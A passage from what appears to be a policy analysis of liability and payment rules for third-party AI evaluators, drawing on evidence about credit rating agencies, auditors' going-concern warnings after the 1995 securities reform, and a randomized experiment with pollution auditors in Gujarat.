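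The study cannot show whether stricter ratings prevented any missed dangers, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the law. It also counts a low rating as a false warning if the bond does not default within a year. This is harsh, since a low rating signals a higher risk of default and does not predict one within 12 months. The results were similar with a two-year limit.

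Extra warnings can do harm even when nobody sues. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the law than similar companies without ratings.

Another part of Dodd-Frank exposed the agencies to liability as experts under section 11 of the Securities Act if they let companies include their ratings in registration statements, so the agencies refused consent. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, the market for asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, then froze until the SEC suspended the rule for these securities. An AI evaluator could likewise refuse to let a developer cite its findings in a prospectus. The reporting model does not cover this choice because it starts after the evaluator has agreed to give an opinion.

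### Auditors after the 1995 reform

US auditors who have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for another year have to give investors a going-concern warning. This warning resembles a finding about a capability threshold because the auditor has to make an uncertain judgment about a client that usually wants a favorable answer. Research reviewed in *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis* (Rickling, Bitter and West, 2020) shows that only about half of the US public companies that went bankrupt had received a warning in their latest audit report.

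The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits by investors. It made class actions harder to bring and generally limited a careless auditor's payment to its own share of the losses. The model predicts fewer warnings after such a change, because M falls.

Three studies found this result:

- Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarizes a study with K. Raghunandan of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. Auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that failed after the Act. Rickling and colleagues note that this held only for companies with few outward signs of financial stress, where auditors had the most room for judgment.
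- Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, looked at 1,871 companies under financial stress, whether or not they later failed. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000.
- Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, studied 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. The decline was especially large among the six biggest audit firms, which had the most money to lose in a lawsuit.

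The studies of bankrupt companies measure missed dangers but not false alarms. If auditors also stopped warning about healthy companies, some investors and borrowers may have benefited. The studies also compare different periods, and the US economy was booming in the late 1990s. The further decline in 1999–2000, years after the Act passed, suggests that something else may have contributed.

Comparing states makes it easier to separate the effect of liability from that of a national boom. In 1992 California's *Bily* decision restricted claims against auditors by outsiders, and in 1995 New Jersey's legislature did much the same by largely reversing *Rosenblum*. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors then became less likely to warn about companies in those two states, compared with companies elsewhere.

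Gu and colleagues studied the opposite change, an increase in legal risk. They measured the risk in each federal appeals court by the probability that Democratic presidents had appointed most of the judges on a randomly selected panel of three, because investors' lawsuits tend to do better before Democratic appointees. Where the risk was higher, smaller audit firms gave more warnings to distressed companies, and more of these were false alarms. The four largest firms did not change significantly. A later version of the work, *Federal judge ideology and the going-concern reporting incentives* (Gu, Hui and colleagues, 2025), found that the judges' politics also had a larger effect on actual lawsuits against the smaller firms.

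These results suggest that AI evaluators would report danger less often if a law protected them only from claims over missed dangers. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Evaluators may worry less about a missed danger than auditors do, because a bankruptcy soon reveals that an auditor failed to warn, whereas a model's dangerous ability may go unnoticed for years. But a mistake that contributed to a mass attack would attract far more attention than an ordinary bankruptcy.

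Legal risk can also change how a person reads the evidence. In *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process* (2005), Allen Blay asked 48 audit managers to assess a struggling company in an online experiment. Managers who faced a high risk of losing the client judged the company more likely to survive and were more likely to recommend a report without a warning. Those who faced a high risk of a lawsuit judged it more likely to fail and leaned towards a warning. The pressure changed the managers' estimate of the risk (p in the model), and Blay concluded that they were probably not consciously shading their reports.

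An AI evaluator might similarly decide that a model's one successful attack was a fluke, or that it was the first sign of a real ability, without noticing that a contract or a lawsuit had influenced the decision. The experiment shows that both pressures can matter, but it used a hypothetical client and had too few participants to establish which is usually stronger.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

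A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they inspect. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

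Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
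3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

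The changes reduced these false clearances by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they didn't have to please a client. This suggests that the new system changed how firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

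None of this involved a change in liability. Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. The regulator could cancel the certification of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The FRONTIER Act also relies heavily on the threat of losing a license. The Gujarat results suggest that this threat does little unless somebody regularly checks the evaluators' work.

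The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, but they did not randomize the bonus separately. They think some of the changes would not work on their own. For example, random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of a real audit.

AI evaluations are also harder to check. Engineers can measure the same chimney again with the same equipment, whereas two careful evaluators may disagree about how to test a model. A regulator could still ask a second evaluator to repeat some tests on a stored copy of the model. This would catch invented or incomplete results but help less with judgments such as whether AI has doubled the pace of a developer's research.

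### Silence, false alarms and client pressure

People who fear that liability will silence evaluators are usually thinking of lawsuits by developers. None of the three bodies of evidence directly tests the effect of such lawsuits. Dodd-Frank and the 1995 reform changed the liability for missing a danger, and the Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid and assigned. The model predicts that a higher F will reduce warnings, but there is little evidence about how much. The rating agencies refused to let companies use their ratings, which shows that evaluators may withdraw when liability rises. Consumers Union, however, kept publishing critical reviews after the Suzuki and Isuzu lawsuits, though it could afford the legal costs.

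The studies of ratings and auditors better support the view that liability for missed dangers causes extra alarms. Whether those alarms are excessive depends on the stakes. A lower bond rating imposes real costs on a healthy company, and its benefit to investors may be small. If a missed danger could lead to mass deaths, it may be worth delaying several safe models to stop one dangerous one. This argument weakens if people stop heeding the alarms, as investors partly did after 2010.

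Weil thinks client pressure is the main problem. He expects the fear of damaging their reputation or losing their license to make evaluators somewhat more rigorous, but not enough to overcome developers' preference for lenient ones. He also doubts that a government could police the evaluators well, because a government with that much expertise would need them less. The false clearances in Gujarat and the commercial pressure on the engineers at Brumadinho support his concern about client pressure.

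METR's public disagreements with Anthropic show that evaluators do not always give in to client pressure. But METR is a nonprofit with a reputation for independence, and neither organization was in a market where many evaluators compete on price. A commercial IVO that depended on two or three developers would be more like the auditors in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also support legal protection for good-faith auditors, provided the auditors follow established best practices and the protection does not leave a liability gap.

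The order of these reforms matters. The evaluator in the earlier table with F at 1, M at 9 and C at 3 reports danger when p exceeds 40 percent. Protecting it completely from the cost of false alarms would lower that cutoff only to 33 percent, while removing the risk of lost business instead would lower it to 10 percent. But if a legislature left F and C unchanged and granted an immunity that cut M from 9 to 2, the evaluator would lose more by reporting a danger than by missing one, and in this model it would never report danger.
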